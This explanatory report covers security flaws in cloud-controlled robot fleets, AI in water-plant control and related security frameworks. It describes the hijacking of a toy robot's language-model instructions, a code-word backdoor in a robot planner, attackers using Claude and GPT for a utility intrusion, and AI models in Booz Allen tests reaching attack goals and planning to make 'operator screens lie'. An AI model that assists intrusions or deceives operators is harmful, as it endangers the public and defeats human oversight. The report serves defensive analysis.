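In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop collected more than 100,000 messages from about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Root.cz's *Robotické vysavače DJI se dají snadno ovládnout a mají dokonce mikrofony*. That count covers only vacuums that sent something in that time, so the flaw may have exposed more. DJI's portable power stations used the same broker and brought the total to over 10,000 devices.

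Azdoufal could see floor plans, battery levels, serial numbers and internet addresses, which indicate a vacuum's rough location. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he could also access live camera pictures and sound from the microphones. As a demonstration, he used a 14-digit serial number to find the vacuum of a journalist at The Verge, the technology site that first reported the flaw. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that he correctly said it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left and, from another country, produced an accurate map of the house.

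The evidence that he could command the machines is narrower. Sims, in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, reports that he could steer the vacuums, and Root.cz reports that he tried this on a friend's. He did not drive thousands of strangers' vacuums. These accounts also do not describe any command to a power station. Such a command could matter more than one to a vacuum, since Malwarebytes notes that the largest set-ups store 22.5 kWh and can run a house during a power cut. If somebody depended on one for medical equipment, a false command to switch off could be dangerous.

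### What DJI repaired

In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says that it found the flaw during a routine internal review in late January and that two outside researchers later reported the same problem. Popular Science dates the repairs to 8 and 10 February. DJI's account and Azdoufal's can both be true, since DJI could have known about the flaw but not yet fixed it when Azdoufal found it. According to Sims, DJI later said that it had already been working on a fix but had not yet deployed it everywhere.

 
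Galaxus, a retailer's magazine, reports that access ended for good on 11 February.

DJI also says that most of the activity it found came from security researchers and that it saw no evidence of misuse. Owners can do little to check this, because a stranger who reads messages at the broker may leave no trace on the vacuum.

In late February, TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* listed two other flaws that were still open. One let people watch a Romo's video without its PIN, and The Verge had withheld the details of the other because it was so serious. DJI's current security page, *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, reports that a 2026 test of a newer model, the Romo P2, and the DJI Home app found no problems of medium risk or higher, and that DJI has fixed the lower-risk ones. The page doesn't say whether the test covered the broker or what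 became of the withheld flaw.

The Romo already held three security certifications from 2025 when Azdoufal connected. One of them confirms, among other things, that a product has no default passwords and installs updates securely. A vacuum can meet both requirements even if its server lets strangers view its camera images.

### A certificate from a dismantled Shark

In July 2026 a researcher who uses the name tokay0 described a similar flaw in Shark robot vacuums, with worse consequences. He took one apart and extracted the certificate that identifies it to the maker's cloud service at AWS. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), anyone with the certificate could send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a group of data centres in one geographic area. An attacker needs physical access to one vacuum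 to extract its certificate, but can then attack the others from anywhere.

Shark vacuums also accepted a message called Exec_Command, which runs a command on the vacuum's computer. According to CyberInsider, tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum he owned to run commands on another he owned, a different model, and then to control its movement. An attacker would also need the target's serial number, or a good guess at it. The vacuums he tested stored the Wi-Fi password in readable text, so a hijacked vacuum in a clinic could give an intruder a way into the clinic's network.

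In 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) responded in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. This is an estimate of exposure, not a count of break-ins. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

An older Shark vacuum with different firmware had stricter permissions, so its maker, SharkNinja, evidently already knew how to restrict a certificate to its own machine. According to James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when James published on 13 July, 134 days after the report. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that SharkNinja patched it on 20 July, a week after James's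 article.

### A toy that changed its story

In October 2026 The Verge published another of Azdoufal's findings, about Eilik and Eiliko, small talking robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. The robots send their owners' speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model writes the replies. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that some of these servers required no login. Outsiders could replace the model, the voice and the instructions that set a robot's personality.

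Azdoufal tried this on a reporter's Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how the toy began calling the reporter Martha and said that her parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and the toy warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit orders. Unlike the DJI and Shark findings, this experiment changed what a real product told a person. Azdoufal said an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 active robots at once, but he did not test this.

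He could also read stored conversations. TechSpot put the number at 13 million, and Cybernews at about 8.3 million. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. An Eiliko weighs about 230 grams, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, so its movements are unlikely to injure anyone. The danger is that a lonely adult or a child may believe what it says.

Energize Lab had not responded to the findings by 17 October. TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, a Turkish report from 30 October, says the company has since apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies and suspended the robots' long-term memory. Those steps would address the main flaws, but the only evidence for them is the company's own account.

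### From vacuums to hospital carts and cars

Any central service that can send commands creates this exposure, whether the machines are vacuums, delivery robots or cars. How badly a false command could hurt someone depends first on weight and speed. A machine of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ carries the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2.$$

The masses and speeds below are round figures chosen for illustration.

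| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules |
| Pavement delivery robot | 50 kg | 1.5 m/s | 56 joules |
| Loaded hospital cart | 300 kg | 1 m/s | 150 joules |
| Car in town | 1,500 kg | 14 m/s | 147,000 joules |

Energy is only part of the danger, since a slow machine with a blade or a gripper can still injure somebody. Yard robots are therefore a closer comparison. Yarbo, which makes them, has admitted that its remote support system managed credentials poorly and gave owners too little visibility and control.

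An intruder who breaks into a car's web service can do less harm if the service cannot drive the car. In 2024, Sam Curry and other security researchers found that outsiders could register as dealers on a Kia website. Starting from a number plate, they could add themselves as users of a car, then locate it, unlock it, sound its horn and start its engine. They could not steer it or work the brakes. Kia repaired the flaws. Starting an engine remotely in a closed garage could still fill the garage with exhaust fumes, but that is a very different danger from steering a car on a motorway. An intruder could do more harm with a driverless car that takes its route from a central service, depending on what else the service can order the car to do.

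A robotic hospital cart can do harm without hitting anyone. If an attacker sends it to the wrong ward, a patient's medicine arrives late, and if its drawers can be opened remotely, the attacker could let anyone nearby take the contents. A nurse who scans the label before giving the medicine would catch a wrong delivery, but the patient would still be without the right medicine. Stopping every cart at once would leave all the wards short.

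Collision sensors on a robot protect people only if an attacker cannot switch them off. Fortune (2017) reported that the security firm IOActive had remotely disabled key safety features on industrial arms from Universal Robots, which work beside people without a cage. IOActive attacked the robot's own software and did not go through a maker's fleet service. But the Shark flaw let an outsider run commands on the machine itself, and a similar flaw in a heavier robot could give an attacker access to its safety software.

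### Limiting what one credential can reach

The direct fix for the DJI and Shark flaws is per-device authorisation. The broker checks that the identity behind a token or certificate matches the machine named in the topic, and rejects the message if it doesn't. Both the maker and the customer can test this with just two robots, by using the first one's credential to try to read data from the second and command it.

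Some of the maker's software still has to reach the whole fleet, for example to send updates, and an intruder in the maker's cloud account might take over that software. Limiting how many machines it can command in an hour would slow the intruder. At 50 an hour, reaching 6,700 vacuums would take 134 hours, or more than five days. The limit would slow urgent repairs just as much, so the maker needs to be able to lift it, but only with a second person's approval.

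A machine's identity is harder to steal if its secret key is kept in a security chip, which uses the key to answer the broker's challenges but never releases it. By contrast, CERT@VDE warns that anyone can easily derive the Wi-Fi encryption key of Ecovacs vacuums from the serial number. A chip would have made it harder for tokay0 to copy his Shark's identity to another computer. It would not have fixed the permissions, and somebody who controls the vacuum's own computer could still use the chip to answer challenges. Nor would it have stopped Azdoufal, who was using a token he was entitled to have.

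### Refusing and stopping without the cloud

A robot should also reject some commands even from its maker's genuine service. A hospital cart could ignore any remote order to exceed walking pace, turn off its bumper or open a drawer outside a ward. These limits should be set in a separate controller that remote commands cannot reprogram, much as industrial plants keep independent limits on their equipment.

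Fixed limits cannot catch every dangerous order, because some actions are harmful only in context. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is dangerous if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. 24 Канал's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача* describes PROTEA, a research system that uses a language model to check each step of a robot's plan against the steps before it. The same researchers had tampered with a robot's planning model so that a code word changed "cut the apple" to "cut the hand", which they demonstrated with a plastic knife and a plastic hand. Shiqi Zhang of Binghamton University said PROTEA detects dangerous plans "quite accurately", but that description is too vague to justify relying on it when a robot handles a real knife. An intruder who controls the robot's computer might also remove the checker.

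The stop button should cut power to the motors directly. If a stop command went through the cloud and took two seconds to arrive, a cart moving at 1 m/s would travel another 2 metres before braking began, and a car at 14 m/s another 28 metres. If the connection failed, the command would never arrive. Restarting should require someone at the machine, because otherwise an attacker could restart it remotely.

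Some robots that lose the cloud service need to move to a safe place under their own control before stopping, because a cart halted in a fire door or a car halted in a fast lane is a hazard. If a cart does stop between wards, the nurse needs a key to open its drawers by hand. Makers can also stop a robot deliberately. TechRadar recounts how another company remotely disabled a vacuum after its owner blocked the data it was sending.

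## AI advice in a water plant: the 2025 guidance for industrial control

Industrial plants that take advice from a remote service, like robot fleets that do so, need to settle what the machine on site should refuse to do. The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA, the American agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyber attacks, wrote it with its Australian counterpart. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed.

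The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand AI and its particular risks, check that a plant needs it before installing it, set rules for and test any AI they install, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. The disclaimer states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary", and existing legal duties continue to apply.

### The layers of a plant

The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The levels and AI uses in the table come from the guidance, and the water-plant examples were added for this report.

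| Level | In a water plant | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | The small computer that sets the pump's speed | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's control screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
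| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents for business tasks, analysis of plant data |

The usual level 1 device is a programmable logic controller (PLC). Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares it to a household thermostat because it reads sensors and operates equipment in response.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can produce a plausible but false reading or explanation, and an operator may act on it. The agencies are more permissive about small predictive models, which some modern controllers already run. For any AI that directly influences control, they advise caution and points where a person can step in, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

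The 2025 guidance also recommends that the AI pass tests on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment that isn't serving customers, before it runs in the working plant. Once it is there, operators should define how poor its performance can get before the process returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

### Readings out, recommendations in

If a cloud AI service gets readings by logging in to the plant's network, anyone who takes over the service may be able to use the same connection. CISA and its partners therefore prefer that the plant push data out, so that the service has no lasting access to the plant's network. Where data has to cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. The strictest form is a data diode, a device that can send signals out of the plant but has no hardware for bringing any in.

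One-way transfer suits the agencies' example, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, because someone can read the prediction in an office and write a work order. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". That qualification matters for a system that recommends chlorine doses, because the recommendation has to get back to the pump.

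An operator could read the recommended dose on an office computer and type it into the plant's controls. An intruder would then have no network connection to exploit, but the operator could still unknowingly enter a false number. Alternatively, the plant could open a channel that accepts only a single number. This would block malicious programs, but the controller would have to check each dose it receives because the number could still be false.

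A supplier can also bring in a connection that the plant did not plan. Some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need the internet to work, so replacing an old controller could open a new path to the outside. The agencies advise operators to:

- ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud
- keep the power to switch its AI features on or off
- require an inventory of the product's software, and find out where any model is hosted
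- require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.

The last request goes further than an ordinary security notice, because a model can recommend a dangerous dose even when its software has no flaw for a vendor to patch.

### A false chlorine dose

Suppose a plant treats 500 m³ of water an hour, and a model in the cloud recommends how much chlorine to add, normally 1 mg/L. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so the pump delivers

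$$500\ \text{m}^3/\text{h} \times 1\ \text{g/m}^3 = 500\ \text{g/h}.$$

An attacker raises the recommendation to 6 mg/L (3,000 g/h) or lowers it to zero.

Drinking-water limits apply to the chlorine left after some of the dose has reacted with germs and other matter in the water. Suppose these reactions use up 0.6 mg/L, so the normal dose leaves 0.4 mg/L. The US Environmental Protection Agency's maximum is 4 mg/L, averaged over a year, and the World Health Organization's guideline value is 5 mg/L. In American plants that treat river or lake water, the chlorine level in water entering the pipes also may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours.

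The next table compares three arrangements. In the third, a separate controller keeps the dose between 0.5 and 2 mg/L, whatever the model recommends.

| False recommendation | Model controls the pump | Operator must approve | Separate controller limits the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mg/L | 3,000 g/h, leaving 5.4 mg/L | 500 g/h if she refuses, 3,000 if she agrees | 1,000 g/h, leaving 1.4 mg/L |
| 0.5 mg/L | 250 g/h, leaving none | 500 g/h if she refuses, 250 if she agrees | 250 g/h, leaving none |
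| Zero | No chlorine | 500 g/h if she refuses, none if she agrees | 250 g/h, leaving none |

**Direct control** lets both attacks reach the water. The high dose leaves more chlorine than either maximum allows, but those limits are set for long-term exposure. One day at 5.4 mg/L would raise a yearly average only from 0.4 to about 0.41 mg/L, and customers would probably complain about the smell. The zero dose is more dangerous, because germs that get past the filters can survive in water that looks and tastes normal.

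**Operator approval** should stop crude attacks, since anyone who runs the plant knows that 6 mg/L is far too much. It is weaker against small, repeated changes. If the model sends a recommendation every five minutes, the operator has 288 to approve each day and may soon approve them without thinking. An attacker who makes each recommendation 0.01 mg/L lower than the last will get from 1 to 0.5 mg/L in 50 steps, a little over four hours, and no single step will look unusual. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may stop noticing its mistakes and lose the skills to work without it. They suggest training operators to check its output against other evidence, such as separate sensors.

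In this example, independent limits work well against too much chlorine but fail against too little. The controller cuts a dose of 6 mg/L to 2 mg/L, and the water stays well below both maximums. It raises a dose of zero to 0.5 mg/L, but the reactions use up all of it.

Rejecting an impossible recommendation would be safer than trimming it. A recommendation of 6 mg/L is evidence that something is wrong with the model or its connection, which makes the next recommendation untrustworthy too. The controller could return to the plant's ordinary dose of 1 mg/L, raise an alarm and ignore the model until somebody has investigated. The same fallback would work when no recommendation arrives. Keeping the last dose would be riskier, because the attacker may have chosen it.

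### Wrong doses inside the limits

An attacker who knows the permitted range can ask for 0.5 mg/L. The controller will accept it, and the plant will gradually lose its protection. How long that takes depends on the water already in storage.

Suppose the treated water passes through a well-mixed tank of volume $V = 2{,}000$ m³ at a flow of $Q = 500$ m³ an hour. The tank starts with $C_0 = 0.4$ mg/L of chlorine. Let $C_{\text{in}}$ be the dose minus the 0.6 mg/L that reacts. A negative value means that the incoming water uses up chlorine already in the tank. If the reactions are fast, the level after $t$ hours is

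$$C(t) = C_{\text{in}} + (C_0 - C_{\text{in}})\,e^{-Qt/V}$$

until it reaches zero. For a dose of 0.5 mg/L, $C_{\text{in}}$ is −0.1. The water leaving the tank falls below 0.2 mg/L after about two hours and has no chlorine left after six and a half. With no dose at all, it falls below 0.2 mg/L in 54 minutes and has none left after two hours. An overdose of 6 mg/L would take about five hours to push the water leaving the tank above 4 mg/L. A laboratory sample every eight hours would therefore come too late in many cases.

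A chlorine sensor at the tank's outlet could catch all three, because it measures the water rather than the instruction. If its alarm sounds at 0.3 mg/L, the operator has 69 minutes before a dose of 0.5 mg/L takes the water below 0.2 mg/L, but only about 28 minutes if dosing stops completely. In that time she has to decide that the alarm is real, find the cause and restore the dose. Thapa and colleagues argue that tests of security tools for infrastructure should measure the whole time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it, because a fast detector is little use if its alarm doesn't help the operator act. A second sensor just after the dosing pump would give her more time.

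The alarm must not depend on the cloud service or on a screen that the attacker can alter. A person must also be nearby to respond, or a controller must restore the normal dose automatically.

The plant needs wide dose limits because muddy river water after a storm might use up 1.5 mg/L of chlorine, and leaving 0.4 mg/L would then take a dose of 1.9 mg/L. A controller capped at 1.2 mg/L would leave that water unprotected even without an attack. Limiting how far the model can move the dose in one shift is more flexible. If it could lower the dose by at most 0.2 mg/L from the operator's setting of 1.0 mg/L, the worst result in ordinary conditions would be a dose of 0.8 mg/L, which leaves exactly the 0.2 mg/L minimum. The operator can set a new starting value when a storm comes. But if she doesn't set the value each shift and the plant carries over the last dose, an attacker can lower the dose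 by another 0.2 mg/L every shift.

### Four routes to the chlorine pump

Each of the four routes described at the start could produce a false recommendation at this plant. The table gives one invented attack for each route and the first control that would catch it.

| Route | Attack | First control to catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief uses the plant's upload key to send the model false readings | The service rejects the key because the request comes from outside the plant | False readings from a computer inside the plant |
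| Exposed interface | A stranger finds the model's settings page open and sets the target to 6 mg/L | The dose limits | A target of 0.5 mg/L |
| Cloud intrusion | An intruder changes the code that returns the recommendation and always asks for 0.5 mg/L | The chlorine alarm | A change too small to set off the alarm |
| Vendor breach | The vendor's update mechanism delivers an altered model | A trial on recorded readings before the update goes live | A model that misbehaves only in conditions the trial leaves out |

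In the first attack, the model works correctly but receives false readings that show plenty of chlorine in the water, so it recommends a lower dose. Checking the model's file or signature would find nothing wrong. If the false readings come from inside the plant, the operator can catch them by comparing the numbers the model received with the sensor's own display.

The table assumes that the attacker works through the AI. An attacker who takes over the controller directly can remove its limits, so the limits belong in a separate device, as on the hospital cart. A physical limit is stronger still, because a pump that can't deliver more than 1,000 g/h won't deliver 3,000, whatever command it receives. Pump size can't guarantee a minimum, however, because an attacker can try to switch the pump off.

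### Upstream compromise and shared suppliers

The guidance covers one plant at a time. The 2026 review by Thapa and colleagues also covers what happens before a model reaches the plant and when many operators depend on the same model. They group 65 of their 226 sources under compromise through data, models and suppliers.

An attacker who tampers with training data can create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under a chosen condition. The trial in the last row of the table would miss the backdoor if the test data never included that condition. At the water plant, the condition might be unusually high flow combined with cold water, which a month of recorded summer readings would not contain. Signatures and component inventories don't solve this, because they record a model's origin and not its behaviour.

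Staff can also expose plant data by using an unapproved AI tool. An engineer who pastes a wiring diagram into a public chatbot to diagnose a fault has sent it to an outside company. CISA and its partners list diagrams and control logic among the data most in need of protection, because this information stays useful to an attacker for years.

Plants that share a model, software library or update channel can fail together, like the hospitals with one supplier. Thapa and colleagues add that such a failure could spread as fast as the automated systems act, leaving people less time to intervene than in older kinds of cascading failure. They also describe protective AI systems that react to one another and make a disturbance worse.

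The evidence for compromise through suppliers is stronger than the evidence for cascades. Supplier compromise has happened repeatedly outside industrial control, as the LiteLLM case showed, and nothing about a water plant's software makes it immune. The claims about cascades rest on the few sources mentioned at the start. For the spread of failures through a shared model, the review cites a survey of security in agent systems and a threat model, not an accident investigation. The review says that AI "plausibly" creates new connections between systems, and the evidence supports roughly that much.

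The source counts are also weak evidence of how common each problem is, because they measure what has been written about. The five totals add up to 320, but one source can count under several headings. The researchers assigned sources to headings by judgement and describe the result as a synthesis, not a statistical analysis. They also cite the December 2025 guidance as evidence that plants have old equipment and strict timing requirements, so the review's agreement with the guidance on those points is not independent confirmation.

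### Attacks on industrial plants

Attackers have disrupted water systems without needing any AI in the plant. On 26 and 27 July 2026, they targeted controllers and remote monitoring equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. They shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls or communications but kept running by hand. Michigan later reported attacks on nine systems.

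Two water systems in Georgia reported breaches, and one, in Clayton County, had temporarily been unable to serve some customers. AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) reports that the county was still waiting to learn whether anyone had attacked its controllers. It also describes a CISA alert of 30 July, in which the agency warned that attackers were changing controllers' passwords to lock operators out and changing network addresses to disconnect the devices. CISA urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

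Officials in the Minnesota communities found no contamination. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water, but this does not necessarily mean the water was contaminated, since utilities often issue such notices as a precaution when pressure falls. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that groups linked to Iran are suspected, but WaterWorld notes that investigators have not publicly attributed the attacks.

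Earlier attacks were equally simple. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer that cites official documents, describes how attackers reached a controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, over the internet in 2023. The controller still had its factory password. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

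These cases support the advice on safe failure more strongly than any experiment with AI does. Manual operation kept the water running in most of the affected Minnesota systems because staff still knew how to run the pumps by hand. That skill could fade in a plant where a model had chosen the chlorine dose for years.

In a second group of cases, attackers use AI as a tool. In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the results. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant's systems, identified it as a valuable target and tried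 many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the plant's operational technology (OT).

The attackers used AI models as tools in this case, and the utility's own AI, if it had any, played no part. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) lists the case in a public monitor of AI incidents because the attackers used AI. A reader who counted such entries could easily mistake them for failures of water utilities' own AI systems.

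Laboratory tests have gone further than the Monterrey attacker did. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes experiments by the consulting firm Booz Allen on an isolated copy of a factory's systems, with real controllers and a robotic arm. AI models met all eight of the firm's attack goals. In one run, a model got from the outer network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in the last test a model took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action.

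In one of those tests, a model found a gateway with open, logged-in connections to 14 devices and noted that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie". An operator who approves doses for the chlorine pump by looking at such a screen would have no real check. In another run, a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote command to start a motor. This is a small example of an independent limit working, although the models often got around obstacles by trying another method.

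*Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an August advisory from the NSA, CISA and other agencies about attacks on Siemens controllers. Help Net Security reported that by October attackers had disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of those disruptions to AI. Attackers may still have used AI to find targets, without leaving traces of it or without investigators disclosing it.

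**A compromised AI component** would be a third kind of case, in which an intruder altered a model, its data or its recommendations inside a working plant. The public accounts of these attacks describe no such event, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Utilities often say little while an investigation continues, and databases of incidents or software flaws may include cases that the press never covered. Attackers have little reason to go through a model while they can reach the controllers directly with a default password.

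A plant might not recognise such a case. If the model and the operator change the dose through the same account, the log will record a wrong dose but not which of them set it. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs and recording its inputs and outputs. An investigator could then see whether the model received false readings, gave a wrong answer to correct readings, or recommended 1 mg/L while somebody else changed the dose.

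## What assessment frameworks ask

The water-plant guidance is voluntary, as are most of the texts that a hospital or a plant can use to check an AI system, but two are law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since March 2023 required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will keep those devices secure. The FDA's guidance on what to submit is not binding.

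Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and comes with a questionnaire for suppliers.

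NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that adds advice about AI to each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, with a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026 but is still reviewing the comments, according to the project's page, now named *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). When the preliminary draft came out, NIST was also still developing its AI control overlays, which adapt the controls in its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI systems.

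| Text | Status | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Section 524B | Law | Makers of medical devices that can go online |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | Organisations that develop or use AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary; suppliers can publish their answers | AI and cloud suppliers and their customers |
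| Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary advice, preliminary draft | Any organisation |
| AI control overlays | Voluntary advice, in development | Users of SP 800-53 |

A customer can make any of the voluntary texts binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

### Who holds the credentials, and how fast can they be revoked?

Outcome PR.AA-01 in NIST's framework reads: "Identities and credentials for authorized users, services, and hardware are managed by the organization." Megas and colleagues give it priority 1 for securing AI systems and advise giving each AI system its own traceable identity. PR.AA-05, also priority 1, covers permissions, including least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the task requires. The AI Controls Matrix has an area for identity and access management. ISO/IEC 42001 has no control devoted to credentials; the older security standard ISO/IEC 27001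 covers those. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 alone is therefore little evidence of how well a supplier protects its keys.

None of these texts sets a maximum time for cancelling a stolen key. In SP 800-53, control AC-2(3) requires an organisation to disable expired or ownerless accounts within a period it chooses. A 90-day period would be allowed, so a customer should ask what period the organisation has chosen.

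A good answer lists every key with its owner, storage location, permissions, expiry date and spending limit. It should also name every person and program that can read each key, because LiteLLM's publishing token was readable by a scanner that did not need it. The supplier should also run a timed drill in which staff revoke a test key and record when the service starts refusing it and when each application works again with the replacement.

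Revocation time is only part of the exposure. If a thief spends at rate $r$, the owner takes $t_d$ hours to detect the theft and $t_r$ hours to revoke the key, the loss is

$$L = r\,(t_d + t_r).$$

METR took about 504 hours to notice. At the average loss of $1,190 an hour, cutting revocation time from a day to an hour would have saved about $27,000 of the $600,000 total. A customer should therefore also ask what would alert the supplier to a stolen key, and how soon.

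### Which interfaces can outsiders reach?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", but doesn't specify which interfaces a provider must close. ETSI's principle 6, on secure infrastructure, is more specific. It requires developers and operators to assess how they control access to APIs, models, data and the pipelines that process them. A developer that offers an API to outsiders must also guard against attacks through it, for example by limiting how often callers can send requests.

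NIST's PR.AA-03 reads "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated". Megas and colleagues give it priority 3 for securing AI systems and note that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They presumably rank it low because AI changes little about authentication, and a missing login is as dangerous on an AI gateway as anywhere else.

A supplier could truthfully answer yes to PR.AA-03, which covers authentication, and still have DJI's flaw, because that flaw was in authorisation, which PR.AA-05 covers. The FDA's guidance lists authentication and authorisation as separate kinds of control, and a questionnaire should do the same.

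The best evidence is a test from outside. The tester lists every address that belongs to the system, including forgotten test machines, tries each one without logging in, and then signs in as one customer and requests another customer's data. The results need a date because they go stale quickly. A server that goes online the day after a yearly scan could be exposed for almost a year before the next one, and attackers typically made their first attempt to exploit an AI flaw on Amazon's decoys within two hours.

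### Who can change models, data and logs?

PR.AA-05 also applies to a system in the cloud, because it includes separation of duties. Under that rule, the person who edits a drug guideline should not be able to approve and publish the edit alone. Principle 5 in the ETSI standard covers version control and protection of models, data and other assets, and principle 12 covers monitoring a system's behaviour. Control A.6.2.8 in ISO/IEC 42001 covers event logs. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically.

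A list of administrators is weak evidence of who can gain administrator access. In Sysdig's case, the user whose credentials were stolen would not have been on one, but could edit a function that ran with an administrator's role. The supplier should therefore provide a report of indirect permissions that shows which functions each user can change and which role each function runs with.

The supplier can check that report in a copy of the account. A tester signs in with the assistant's role, then tries to alter a guideline, replace a function's code and turn off logging. Each attempt should fail and set off an alert. Testing only the administrators' accounts would miss this route, since administrators are supposed to have these rights.

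The logs need a similar check. A supplier that claims to record prompts and answers should be able to find a specific answer from the previous week, show which model version and instructions produced it, and name everyone who could have deleted the record.

### Which suppliers can reach the system?

NIST's draft has ten outcomes on suppliers, GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-10. GV.SC-04 reads "Suppliers are known and prioritized by criticality". Megas and colleagues explain that AI makes organisations more reliant on others for data, computing power, models and the services that run them. GV.SC-05 calls for security requirements in contracts, and GV.SC-08 calls for including suppliers in incident planning. The draft gives priority 1 to GV.SC-07, which covers a supplier's risks throughout the relationship.

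The draft is weaker on what happens after a contract ends. It covers this in GV.SC-10 but gives it priority 3. The general advice there is to study the terms on data ownership before using a supplier. That would help a hospital like Rochester Regional, a former Xsolis customer, only if someone later checked that the supplier had deleted the data.

Control A.10.3 in ISO/IEC 42001 and principle 7 of the ETSI standard both cover suppliers, and the AI Controls Matrix has an area for supply-chain transparency. GV.SC-02 suggests an inventory of the components in an AI system. Section 524B requires one from makers of the devices it covers, in the form of a software bill of materials "including commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components". Section 524B applies to a ward assistant only if the assistant counts as a medical device, and some software that only supports a doctor's decision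 does not count as one.

A customer should compile its list of suppliers from its systems as well as its contracts. Otherwise, the list will omit companies like Context.ai, which held a token for Vercel's Google accounts although Vercel had never hired it. For each supplier, the customer needs to know what the token gives access to, when it expires and who can cancel it. A former supplier's entry should include the date and proof of deletion.

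### Does the system fail safely?

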